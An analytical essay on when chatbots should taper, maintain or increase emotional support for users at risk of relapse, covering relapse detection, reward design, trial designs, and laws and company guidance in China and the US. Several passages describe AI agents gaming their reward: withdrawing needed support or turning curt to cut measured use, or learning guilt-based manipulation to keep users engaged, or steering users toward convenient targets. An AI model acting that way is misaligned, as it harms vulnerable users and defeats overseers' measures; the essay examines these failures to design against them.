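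The 12 missed relapses matter more for planned fading than the false alarms. A company might tell users that it can safely reduce support because it will restore it as soon as they get worse. At this detection rate, the company would miss two in every five relapses and might notice others too late. A promise to resume support therefore can't by itself justify withdrawing it.

Detecting a relapse also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Gumley and colleagues describe a British trial in which patients and staff had written crisis plans together. When crises came, staff followed their usual practice and didn't consult the plans.

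### Less contact means less data

The accuracy figures come from people researchers monitored closely. Smit and Snippe excluded some participants, including those who had not completed at least 80 percent of the questionnaires for a month or more. The rest typically answered about 88 percent, or more than four questionnaires a day. A user whose chatbot has been gradually withdrawing emotional support for six months may write to it only twice a week.

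In the control-chart example, a lasting increase in restlessness took eight readings to set off an alarm. That is eight days with daily ratings but eight weeks with weekly ones, by which time many relapses would have ended or led to hospital admission. Lowering the limit would trigger the alarm sooner but also cause more false alarms. Because tapering makes ratings less frequent, it weakens the monitoring that is meant to make it safe.

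Silence also becomes harder to interpret when conversations are less frequent. Suppose a man who used to talk to a chatbot every night now talks to it once a week. Two silent nights in a row would have stood out before. If he now misses two weeks, he may have joined a choir and forgotten about the chatbot, or he may be unable to get out of bed. Missed conversations are also unlikely to be random, because people who sense a relapse coming may avoid anyone who would notice.

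An agent could reduce this problem by tapering the conversations while continuing to monitor him. The man might talk to it once a week but still answer two questions every other day, chosen from his relapse signature. While he is well, they could agree on what the agent should do if he stops answering, such as sending a message on the third day and contacting his sister on the seventh. If he finds the questions intrusive and turns them off, the agent should not treat the lack of bad news as evidence that he is well.

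## How should an agent decide whether to taper, maintain or increase support?

Relapse alarms miss too many relapses for an agent to rely on them alone when deciding whether to reduce support. The agent also needs a goal that doesn't penalize it for giving help, a rule for weighing the risks of tapering against those of continuing, and a way to try a reduction without endangering the user's health. Nobody has tested a complete policy like this with chatbot users, so a designer has to borrow from medicine, tutoring and research on companion software.

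### Why rewarding or penalising use fails

Developers train an agent partly by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards whatever scores higher. The score is called a reward. A designer worried about emotional dependence might choose this one:

*reward = user's wellbeing − penalty × hours of use*

Suppose a woman with recurrent depression talks to a chatbot for 20 hours a month, and without these conversations she would relapse in the fourth month. If the chatbot were penalized for each hour of use and scored month by month, it would gain by ending the conversations now, because the penalty would stop at once and the relapse would come later. Scoring it over a whole year would help by taking the relapse into account, but it would still be penalized for the hours she needed. It could also raise its score by becoming curt, since people use an unpleasant chatbot less.

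Rewarding use has the opposite fault, because every user then appears to need more support. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that claimed to need them and made affection conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure him of her love. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. In one example, the character grabbed the user's wrist. These tactics increased engagement, so an agent rewarded for use could learn them without anyone intending it.

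Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, score each reply instead of counting hours:

*score = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness*

Their system writes several possible replies and sends the one with the highest score. On invented conversations, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.41. About four-fifths of that gain came from less coercive replies, while the dependency rating hardly changed, from 2.33 to 2.30. The same software chose the replies and graded them. The only human rater preferred the new system's reply in 14 of 24 cases, close to the 12 expected by chance.

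Manir and Oates want the agent to encourage independent coping in every user. This goal is a bigger problem for people who need lasting support. Their system estimates how vulnerable a user is and uses the estimate to make its replies more cautious, but the goal stays the same. Telling a man with bipolar disorder that the chatbot will be there tomorrow night as usual might count as fostering dependency, even if the nightly conversation keeps his sleep regular.

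### A target for each user

A better objective would give each user a target level of support and penalise lost human contact instead of use:

*score = wellbeing over the coming year − a × distance from the target − b × human contact displaced*

The weights *a* and *b* set how much each penalty matters. The agent's penalty for giving too little support is the same as for giving too much. The target is the level that the user has agreed to, with a clinician if she has one. Displaced contact is time with other people that she has lost because of the chatbot.

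Two invented users each talk to a chatbot for 30 hours a month. The scores count one point per hour and leave out wellbeing.

| | Widower with nobody else | Woman who has stopped seeing her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Target hours | 30 | 15 |
| Hours of human contact displaced | 0 | 8 |
| Score if use is penalised | −30 | −30 |
| Score if use is rewarded | +30 | +30 |
| Score with a target and a displacement penalty | 0 | −23 |

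Only the last objective distinguishes the two. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed Character.AI users, similarly argue that a product can look successful when judged by time spent while it displaces beneficial human contact. They suggest companions that join in conversations and activities with the user's family or friends. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents involving AI agents and found unhealthy dependency in 54. In 49 of those, reliance mostly grew as the agent displaced people the user might have turned to. The paper covers only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often reliance does harm.

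Displacement is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much the woman would have seen her sister without the chatbot. An agent could ask about her social life at the start and notice changes. But if her sister emigrates, her human contact will fall even though the chatbot didn't cause it. Penalizing the agent for any drop in contact would push it to withdraw just when she needs it more, so the agent has to ask why the contact fell.

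An agent could also cheat by talking her into a target that matches whatever it already provides. Someone other than the agent should therefore keep the record of what she agreed to, and her wellbeing score should not depend only on the agent's impression. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) argues for showing trade-offs openly instead of combining them into one reward. Some choices should not be traded off. For example, if a user is suicidal, the agent should suspend the taper whatever the score.

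### A rule for tapering

A target still has to come from somewhere. For a user at risk of relapse, this rule compares the two possible mistakes:

*taper if extra risk of relapse × harm of relapse < harm of continuing*

The extra risk is her chance of relapse within a year if she tapers, minus her chance if she continues. Dividing both sides by the harm of relapse gives a threshold:

*taper if extra risk < harm of continuing ÷ harm of relapse*

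*Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) uses the same ratio to decide who should be treated. If a patient can't decide whether to take a drug that lowers her risk of an illness by 5 percentage points, she is in effect counting the illness as 20 times as bad as the drug.

Suppose a user thinks a relapse would be 10 times as bad as another year of check-ins. She should then taper only if doing so raises her risk of relapse by less than 10 percentage points. If it raises the risk by 3 points, the expected harm is 0.03 × 10, or 0.3, compared with 1 for continuing, so she should taper. If it raises the risk by 17 points, the expected harm is 1.7, so she should keep the support.

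No one has measured this extra risk for AI support. The 10 to 1 ratio and the 3 points are invented, and the 17 points come from the ANTLER trial of antidepressants. *Internet- and mobile-based aftercare and relapse prevention interventions* reviews the nearest digital evidence, and found five studies of relapse with mixed results. In one, 13.7 percent of people who had internet-based CBT relapsed within two years, compared with 60.9 percent of the control group. Another found no significant difference. These studies also tested adding a programme, not withdrawing support people already used. With results ranging from no clear difference to 47 points, an agent can't tell which side of a 10-point threshold a particular user falls on.

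The rule is still useful because it depends on the extra risk from tapering, not on the user's total risk. *The threshold model revisited* describes an older medical rule that recommends treatment once the probability of disease is high enough, so it would not distinguish between these two risks.

The threshold also depends on what the user values. At a ratio of 50 to 1, it falls to 2 points and both invented users should keep their support. At 5 to 1, it rises to 20 points and both should taper. If a widower enjoys the conversations and they don't take the place of other people, continuing does him no harm, so his threshold is zero. Losing the conversations is a further reason not to taper. For a woman whose chatbot is reinforcing a delusion, continuing may do more harm than tapering could.

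The same comparison applies to increasing support. Suppose extra check-ins would lower a man's risk of relapse from 30 to 25 percent, and he considers a relapse 10 times as bad as the burden of a year of his current check-ins. The increase is then worthwhile if the extra contact would add less than half that year's burden. A visit from a nurse might achieve more than either level of contact.

Better predictions would not always improve these decisions. Vickers and colleagues tested a model that estimated how much each patient with colorectal cancer would gain from chemotherapy. The model helped patients who wanted a moderate benefit before accepting chemotherapy. But patients who would have accepted it for even a small benefit did worse on average if they followed the model than if they all had the treatment. At worst, using the model was equivalent to one additional death or recurrence per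 143 patients. By the same logic, a user whose greatest fear is relapse should be slow to give up support just because software predicts that she can do without it.

### What can an agent find out?

An agent can't calculate the extra risk, but it can gather evidence about whether a user still needs support. All of it can mislead.

A user's stated wishes are the most direct evidence, but they will change. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), Quan, Ding and colleagues gave 19 adults an emotional-support companion for 14 days. One man moved from seeking empathy to wanting practical suggestions. Another participant sometimes wanted only to be heard and found solutions overwhelming. The researchers recommend asking what the person wants now and letting newer requests override older ones. That is good advice for a conversation, but an agent could misread it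 by taking a request for advice instead of comfort tonight as a wish for less support next year. The study didn't test a taper by withdrawing the companion from anyone who still wanted it, and its participants were all aged 18 to 33.

She may also volunteer her *history of illness*. If she mentions two hospital stays, that is important, but if she mentions none, she may be ashamed of them or may never have been diagnosed. The agent can also forget or misuse what she says. Twelve of the 19 participants said the companion forgot earlier context, and one found that it relied too heavily on what they had said when signing up. An agent could taper carelessly because it has forgotten a hospital stay, or keep acting on an old note about depression years after it stopped being relevant.

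*Other people in her life* matter if they would help her, but how often she mentions them may not show whether they would. A user who mentions her brother every day may be arguing with him, and one who never mentions her friends may prefer to keep them private. The chatbot may also have influenced what she says about them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one companion told a user that her parents might not understand how precious a concert was to her. An agent that talks like this could weaken a relationship and then take its weakness as a sign that she needs more support.

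Days without contact give the agent some evidence of whether a user needs its support. If a man sleeps badly whenever he skips the evening conversation, he may need it, or he may be skipping it because he already feels low. If he sleeps well without it, the reason may be that he is staying with his daughter. With his permission, the agent could choose the days off at random and compare his sleep, which would remove most of this bias. But the comparison would show only the effect of missing a day when he knows the agent will be back tomorrow, and a relapse can take months to develop.

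Finally, the user may *use a skill without a prompt*. If she mentions in passing that she went for a walk when her thoughts began to spiral, that is better evidence than if she repeats a technique the chatbot has just suggested. Quan and colleagues asked participants in the evening what they had done with earlier advice, and 24 of 44 usable replies described trying it with a good result, but those people had the advice fresh in their minds. Even a skill she uses unprompted may fail her during the next episode, and it may not be what was keeping her well.

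A drop in message length is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that a user is recovering or losing interest. Over the 14 days, participants wrote messages that were about 4 percent shorter each day, yet they used the companion about as often and rated it slightly more helpful. Several had learned how much they needed to write.

Confiding in a chatbot is no better a test. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users harmed by companion chatbots often depended on them while also trusting them, confiding in them and seeing them as genuine companions. But people who benefit from a chatbot may do the same.

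### Asking instead of diagnosing

A diagnosis that an agent infers from conversation, such as bipolar disorder or recurrent depression, is a bad basis for reducing someone's support. Using such inferences to set the level of support might, however, help the agent identify people who don't know they are ill or don't want to say so.

Reading emotion from text is hard. Quan and colleagues compared their companion's estimates of participants' feelings with what the participants reported. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.67 for how pleasant the feeling was but only 0.24 for how worked up the person was. One participant explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Diagnosis is harder, because it depends on how long symptoms last, what happened in earlier years and whether something else explains the symptoms.

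People also change what they write when they notice how software interprets it. One participant softened her wording because the companion kept exaggerating her feelings. A user who suspected that the chatbot was checking for signs of mania might stop mentioning her best days.

Asking the user is more accurate than inference on the points that matter most for a taper. The agent can ask whether she has been unwell like this before, what happened the last time support ended, who else is helping her and what the start of a relapse looks like. Two people with the same diagnosis could give very different answers. The agent should date what it records, let her see and correct it, and separate what she said from what the software inferred.

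Asking users whether they still need support fails when they can't recognise that they are ill. A man in a manic episode may say that he has never felt better and wants the check-ins to stop. The agent should respect a request for less contact, but it should not treat his answer as evidence that he is well. It can also use conversation patterns without diagnosing him. If he has been writing until four in the morning all week, the agent can ask about his sleep and postpone any taper it had planned to suggest.

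### A taper that can be reversed

An agent can't know the extra risk beforehand, so any reduction in support should be a trial that is easy to undo. Research on AI tutors provides some evidence on how to increase and reduce help. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave 131 adults three programming tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor answered whatever people asked. Another only asked questions, unless the learner was giving up or had been stuck for a long time. The third started with a light prompt, gave more help each time the learner failed to use it, and returned to the lightest level as soon as the learner did.

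The tutor that adjusted its help gave away the complete answer in 6 percent of sessions, compared with 16 percent for the tutor that asked questions and 60 percent for the tutor that gave answers on request. Learners found the adjusting tutor less frustrating than the questioning tutor but more frustrating than the answering tutor.

The most useful result for emotional support is that, when deciding whether to reduce help, the tutor should consider what a learner writes about more than how much they explain. When a learner's message was about the decision they were stuck on, the tutor later had to settle 29 percent of the open decisions itself, compared with 40 percent when the message was about something else. By the same reasoning, a chatbot meant to protect a man's sleep should ask about his sleep before reducing support, because a long and cheerful message about his holiday is poor evidence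 that he can manage with less.

A chatbot can't check whether "I'm fine" is true the way test cases could show whether the learners' programs worked. The experiment took place in one sitting and didn't test whether people could manage later without the tutor. The tutor also withdrew most of its help after one success and restored it one step at a time, which would be the wrong pace for someone who might relapse. Getting this wrong sets a programmer back a few minutes, but it could set a person with recurrent depression back months. An agent supporting that person should reduce help one step at a time and restore all of it at once.

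Suppose he has had two episodes, has been well for 14 months and has a check-in every evening. If he meets the conditions for stepping down, a trial could work like this:

1. **Agreement.** While he is well, the agent explains what would change and why it might be worth trying. He can refuse and lose nothing.
2. **One small reduction.** Check-ins fall from seven evenings a week to five, on days he chooses. He can still start a conversation whenever he likes.
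3. **A review date.** They set one for 12 weeks later, and the five evenings continue until then.
4. **Conditions for restoring support.** He names his own, such as waking at four for three nights running or missing work. The agent adds two unanswered check-ins in a row. Any one of these brings back all seven evenings that day.
5. **A standing way back.** During the trial and after it, a single message from him restores the earlier level. The agent doesn't ask him to prove that he is ill.

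Cutting two evenings at a time, with 12 weeks between cuts, would take him from seven check-ins a week to one a week over 24 weeks. That is slow, but nobody else is waiting for his place. The 12-week gap is a judgement. In ANTLER, the people who had stopped their antidepressants were clearly doing worse at 12 weeks, but many relapses came later, so a good review at that point does not prove that the next reduction is safe.

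If he becomes depressed in the ninth week, he might have relapsed even without the reduction. The agent should still restore his support, because doing so has little downside, and wait several months before raising the subject again. If he becomes depressed again after a second attempt, maintenance support is the better plan.

Giving the user control may also make the process less stressful. In *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox*, Zhang, He and Santos (2026) let students practising for job interviews with a robot choose when to hear its feedback. The students said this control eased their anxiety, but there were only eight of them, and having practised twice before may also have helped.

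Proposing a taper might itself unsettle people, as it may have in *Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication*. An agent should therefore accept a refusal and not raise the subject every week.

### What to do when the answer is unclear

An agent should by default keep support at its current level for someone with a history of serious relapse. A taper that triggers a relapse may do damage that restoring the check-ins can't repair, while check-ins that prove unnecessary after three months are easy to end. This default applies only when continuing is fairly harmless. If the conversations are feeding a delusion or keeping the user from other people, the agent should change them promptly, though not necessarily by reducing them.

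For a student who has never been seriously ill, the default can be to stop contacting him and let him return when he wants. When the default is to maintain support, the agent should still review it every few months.

When a clinician is treating the user, the clinician and user should decide on any taper together. The agent can suggest one and, with the user's permission, tell the clinician how often it talks with the user and what about. The clinician needs this information to judge whether ending the conversations is safe. The agent may pause a reduction or restore earlier support without waiting for an appointment, because either step is easy to reverse.

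*A Sequential Adaptive Intervention Strategy Targeting Remission and Functional Recovery* (McGorry, Mei and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial for young people at very high risk of psychosis. In the trial's last stage, participants took an antidepressant or a placebo. Those who had got worse or not responded after 12 weeks helped decide whether to carry on, raise the dose or add another treatment.

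The user and clinician may disagree. Suppose a psychiatrist thinks that a man's nightly conversations with the agent keep him going over the same worries, but the man wants to continue them. Both may be satisfied if the agent stops rehearsing the worries with him and helps him plan the next day instead. If not, an adult who can make his own decisions should normally decide whom or what he talks to, but he isn't entitled to have the agent repeat whatever is making him ill.

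### Can "maintenance" excuse engagement-seeking?

A company that profits from use has a reason to favor lasting support. It could label its heaviest users as people who need ongoing support and present their subscriptions as care. A message asking how someone has been sleeping could be meant to check for relapse or to get them to open the app. One user interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* suspected that her companion's occasional messages were partly the platform "trying to nudge me into chatting".

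There is a serious risk that a company will use "maintenance" as an excuse to retain users, and good intentions do not remove it. But a company that wanted to cut its computing costs could misuse "independence" just as easily. Companies should therefore have to justify decisions to maintain or reduce support, and let outsiders check them. Maintenance support should have a stated purpose, a level the user has agreed to and a review date, and it should be easy to leave. The chatbot should never claim to be lonely or hurt, because users could then stay out of guilt and end up looking after it. Staff who set the level of support should not have targets for retaining users or for "graduating" them from support.

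Auditors could run several checks:

| Check | Worrying result |
|---|---|
| Simulated users try to say goodbye | The agent appeals to guilt, claims to need them or ignores the goodbye |
| Two simulated users talk for the same number of hours, but only one is losing friends | The agent treats them alike |
| A simulated user asks for earlier support back | She has to argue, wait or pay more |
| Auditors compare support decisions with billing records | Profitable users get "maintenance" and costly ones get tapers |
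| Independent researchers follow up people after a taper, including those who left | More of them relapse or lose contact with others than the company reports |

The first check is based on *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, which suggests auditing whether a feature supports the user or makes it harder for them to leave. Tests with simulated users can reveal manipulation, but only the last check can show whether the policy keeps people well, because simulated users can't relapse.

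### Trials that would test the policy

A discontinuation trial could measure the extra risk directly. The plan for ANTLER, *A randomised controlled trial assessing the use of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine*, could serve as a template. It schedules follow-up at 6, 12, 26, 39 and 52 weeks and measures the number of weeks until each person's first new episode. A chatbot trial could randomly assign long-term users who are well to keep their support or begin the reversible taper. Users would know their group, so interviewers who did not know it should assess them. ANTLER excluded people older than 74. A trial meant to inform support for isolated older people would need to include them and measure loneliness and human contact as well as relapse.

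The trial would have to be large. If 39 percent of people relapsed with continued support, as in ANTLER, researchers would need about 380 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point increase in relapse, and about 4,200 per group for a 3-point increase. The trial would also have to be long. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 trials of AI emotional support that found short-term benefits for depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials reported no follow-up beyond eight weeks.

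A third group could keep their current support without being offered a taper, to test whether the offer itself does harm. Researchers should count relapses among everyone assigned to taper, including those who refuse or return to their old level of support.

The same data could show whether an agent's choices improve on a simple rule such as keeping everyone's support. Vickers and colleagues would look only at people whose random assignment happened to match what the agent recommended, and then calculate:

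*net benefit = fall in relapse rate − share of users kept on support × threshold*

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 500 would relapse if everyone tapered and 400 if everyone continued. If an agent keeps support for half of them, 420 relapse. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the agent's choices have a higher net benefit (0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03) than continuing for everyone (0.10 − 0.10 = 0). With a threshold of 2 points, the agent's choices score 0.07 and continuing for everyone scores 0.08, so for people who fear relapse that much, continuing support for everyone is slightly better.

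A discontinuation trial compares two plans, but an agent has to keep adjusting its support. A *sequentially randomised trial* tests a series of decisions by randomly assigning people again at later stages, with options that depend on how they are doing. The first stage could assign users to keep seven chatbot check-ins a week or drop to five. After 12 weeks, users in the reduced group who were still well would be randomly assigned to stay at five or drop to three. Those who had got worse would all return to seven, and a randomly chosen half would also get regular calls from a person. Comparing the two halves would show whether restoring the check-ins is enough.

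*Evaluation of Various Support Intensities of Digital Mental Health Treatment* (Andrews, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned two-stage trial that starts people on a digital programme alone and adds a little or a lot of help from a therapist if they don't improve. The trial tests how to increase support, and a trial of tapering could use the same structure in reverse.

The trial by McGorry and colleagues shows that such a design can quickly run short of participants. It enrolled 342 people and assigned those who recovered to monthly supportive sessions or to monitoring alone, which is close to the choice between maintaining and reducing support. But only 8.5 percent, or about 29 people, were in sustained remission after the first six weeks, and nearly half of those who entered the second stage discontinued it. A chatbot trial would do better to recruit people who are already well.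 It should also keep following those who delete the app, because some will have stopped using it when they became ill.

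## Do current laws and company policies leave room for lasting support?

Laws in China, California and New York allow a chatbot to support someone for years, but none of them requires a company to keep doing so. Only China's rules treat emotional dependence in adults as a danger in itself, and only China's rules give users any protection when a service ends. OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance for their models that fits better with lasting support. That guidance governs how a model replies, but the company can still withdraw the model.

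### China's Interim Measures

Five Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa Partners has published a full translation (2026). The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, teaching tools and customer service are exempt if they don't offer such interaction.

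The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the first draft, from December 2025, targeted addiction and other psychological harm. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, quotes the psychology researcher Wang Zhechen, who says children and older adults are more likely to become attached to AI because it is always available, endlessly patient and compliant.

The final text is milder than the draft, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates in full.

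| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated relatives | Banned for older users | Banned for minors only |
| Emergency contacts | Required for minors and older users | Companies must ask every user for a guardian or emergency contact |
| Dependence | Companies assess how dependent users are | Companies warn users who show signs of excessive dependence |
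| Suicidal crisis | A human takes over the conversation | The company intervenes and alerts the guardian or emergency contact |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to stop for a while | Reminder to watch the time |
| Conversation records | Users can delete them | Users can copy or delete them |

A widow in China may therefore talk to a chatbot that imitates her late husband, which the draft would have prevented. The ban might have protected a man with dementia who mistook such a chatbot for his wife. The final text requires companies to guide older users towards healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. It also encourages companies to offer companionship to older people and support to "particular groups", which it doesn't define.

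China's main rule on emotional dependence is ambiguous. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 8 prohibits catering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also joins the two harms with "and", but Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) treats either one as enough. A company whose companion talks every night to a widower with no other relationships is probably safe if the rule requires both harms, but if either is enough, the company has to worry about how attached he has become.

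The two-hour reminder matters less for lasting support than it might seem, because it depends on the length of a single sitting. A man with bipolar disorder who talks for half an hour every night for ten years would never see it, but someone who chats all day one Sunday would see it several times. The full text applies the reminder to all users, although Latham & Watkins link it to signs of dependence.

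The requirement to name an emergency contact could be a bigger obstacle. It makes sense for a user whose sister would come round if the company rang her, but the most isolated users may have nobody to name. The text includes no instructions for handling such cases. Others may have someone to name but not want that person to know they are suicidal, so they might hide it from the chatbot too.

### The end of a service

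When a user asks to leave, a company must end the conversation promptly and may not prolong it to keep them. This protects users from being manipulated into staying and does not restrict those who want to continue.

If the company itself wants to end the service, it must tell users in advance, or promptly publish a notice if it can't. The rules set no minimum notice period. The right to copy conversations could help a user rebuild a companion elsewhere or show a new therapist what had helped, but no company has to accept the copy.

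Events in the first weeks showed that this guarantees little. According to Just Security, the two largest Chinese AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-made companions around 15 July, with about ten days' notice. The apps had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, though many of those people would have used only the general assistants, which remained available. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to another of its apps, built for companionship.

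The Interim Measures did not order these closures. They leave companies to work out which products offer "continuing emotional interaction", and the big companies responded by removing features that existed purely for companionship. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for ByteDance, but regulators can also order a company to stop the service.

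A company therefore risks punishment for making users dependent on its companions, but very little for removing the companions with notice. Companies must file safety assessments, whose listed topics include how long people use the service and how it handles crises, but not what happens to users who lose it. Article 10 requires companies to set safety requirements for ending a service. It gives no details, though regulators could interpret it to cover vulnerable users.

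### Should the law identify people with mental illness?

The special protections in the Interim Measures depend on age. In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, a Chinese law journal article, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise this because it leaves out adults with mental illness or intellectual disability. They point out that the European Union's AI Act also recognises people made vulnerable by disability or their social or economic situation.

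Under one proposal, companies would assess each user's risk before offering the most immersive features, and again if the user's behaviour changes. Users could challenge the result and ask for a person to review it. Companies could not use the assessment for pricing or advertising.

This would let companies treat a woman with recurrent psychosis differently from a bored student. But the proposal treats her illness almost entirely as a reason for restriction. A company would need a nominated contact's agreement before giving her emotional companionship, even though Dong and Wang insist that the contact should not control access. For high-risk users who have no guardian or nobody able to intervene, the company could limit the most immersive features or, if necessary, suspend them.

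Some of those users would be safer, because a chatbot can reinforce a delusion and a person who lives alone has nobody to notice. But the rule would take support away from people because they have no other support, without requiring anyone to provide a replacement. If the assessment also covered what the user would lose, it could lead to a different decision, such as keeping the conversations while removing the role play.

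### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed that October, is mostly about crises and children. A companion chatbot can operate only if its company has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The law requires reminders to take a break, at least every three hours, only for users the company knows are minors.

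An adult in California can talk to a companion every evening for years without this law treating it as a problem. If the company shuts the companion down, the law gives her no right to notice or to a copy of her conversations.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols. The count will not show whether anyone called the helpline. The law does not require a chatbot to end the conversation after a referral, but a cautious company might end it anyway, since injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

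New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani, 2025). The law requires a crisis protocol and a notice telling users, adults as well as children, that they aren't talking to a human. Users must get this notice at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

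The full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions without a prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Maintenance support needs the second feature, because a check-in is an unprompted question about how someone is. Since the law covers only systems with all three features, a company could avoid it by making its chatbot wait for users to write first, but this would remove the check-ins that someone sliding into depression needs. The law's duties are light, so few companies are likely to redesign a product to escape them.

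The ElliQ robots that New York State gives older residents may well meet this definition. A daily notice would be a small burden for someone like Georgeann Krell, but it would tell her nothing new, since she already insists on remembering that her device is a machine.

Just Security reports that two more state laws, Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, take effect on 1 January 2027 and focus on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. For minors, they also restrict manipulative tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment. Just Security describes no duty in either law to keep a service running or warn users before it ends, and no US law that prohibits inducing dependence in adults.

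### OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. In an announcement that month, OpenAI described the reliance it was worried about as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

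Under that definition, long use is not a problem in itself. A man whose nightly conversation with a chatbot keeps his sleep regular would not meet it if he still sees his friends and goes to work. When a user says they prefer the chatbot to people, OpenAI wants it to reply warmly and explain that it is meant to add to the support they get from others rather than replace it.

In the announcement, OpenAI reported testing an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. Its automated grading found that 97 percent of the model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. Mental health experts who compared the model's replies with GPT-4o's found 42 percent fewer undesirable ones.

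These are large improvements by OpenAI's own standard, but the company also chose the conversations and ran the tests. They measured only the model's replies, so they don't show whether users later saw more of their friends or felt abandoned. The announcement gave no figure for how often models make the opposite mistake of pushing away someone who needs them. A model could score well by mentioning friends and family in every reply.

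Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, leaves more room for lasting support. Under it, Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while caring that the person has other good sources of support. Whether the reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. That test doesn't require the reliance to shrink over time.

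But the constitution describes what Anthropic intends, which is not evidence of what Claude does. The test is also hard to apply to a severely depressed person, because she may endorse less support than she needs.

Neither company's guidance guarantees that a particular model will stay available. Even a good policy on emotional replies could not have helped the users who lost GPT-4o. A company that wanted to maintain continuity would also need a policy for its product managers, covering advance notice, the transfer of conversations, and changes to a model's manner.

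### Medical regulators and professional bodies

Medical device regulators mostly look at what a company claims about its product. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression can count as a medical device, while one sold for companionship or general wellbeing usually doesn't, even if many of its users are severely ill. In November 2025, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised by then.

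Authorisation would bring evidence and oversight, but probably not for long-term use unless regulators asked for it, because a company could win approval with a trial lasting a few weeks. A company that claims its chatbot keeps people well ought to support that claim with a discontinuation trial.

An American Psychological Association health advisory issued in the same month warned people not to substitute chatbots and wellness apps for care from a qualified professional, and called for safeguards against unhealthy dependence. Illinois had gone further in August 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering therapy delivered by AI.

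These positions are reasonable, given how little evidence there is for chatbots in serious illness. But they are harder to follow for people who can't afford a therapist, including some of the chatbot users Vecchione and colleagues interviewed.

### Who pays for rules that push users away?

There is a good case for making people pause, because companies can profit from attachment and people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar quoted by Xinhua, wants systems to remind confused users that they are talking to a machine and encourage them to spend more time with friends and family.

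That advice could help a woman who has drifted away from her friends, but an 84-year-old man who has outlived his would be reminded of it every evening. If the reminders make him feel foolish and he stops talking to the chatbot, he will have nobody, even though the company's records will show less dependence.

In an interview in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the center's deputy secretary-general, Xin Yanyan, calls the balance between users' autonomy and necessary protection a key question that regulators will have to keep working on. Rules can avoid part of this conflict by restricting what companies do to users rather than how much support users receive. A ban on making users feel guilty when they say goodbye protects the woman without taking any support away from the man. The same is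 true of a ban on designing a product to replace other people, as long as regulators don't treat every companion for an isolated person as a breach.

Rules that respond to a user's behaviour are harder to get right, because the same 30 hours a month can harm one user and be valuable to another. Before warning a user about dependence, a company could ask who else they talk to. If the user said nobody, the company could offer to help them find a visitor and leave the conversations unchanged.
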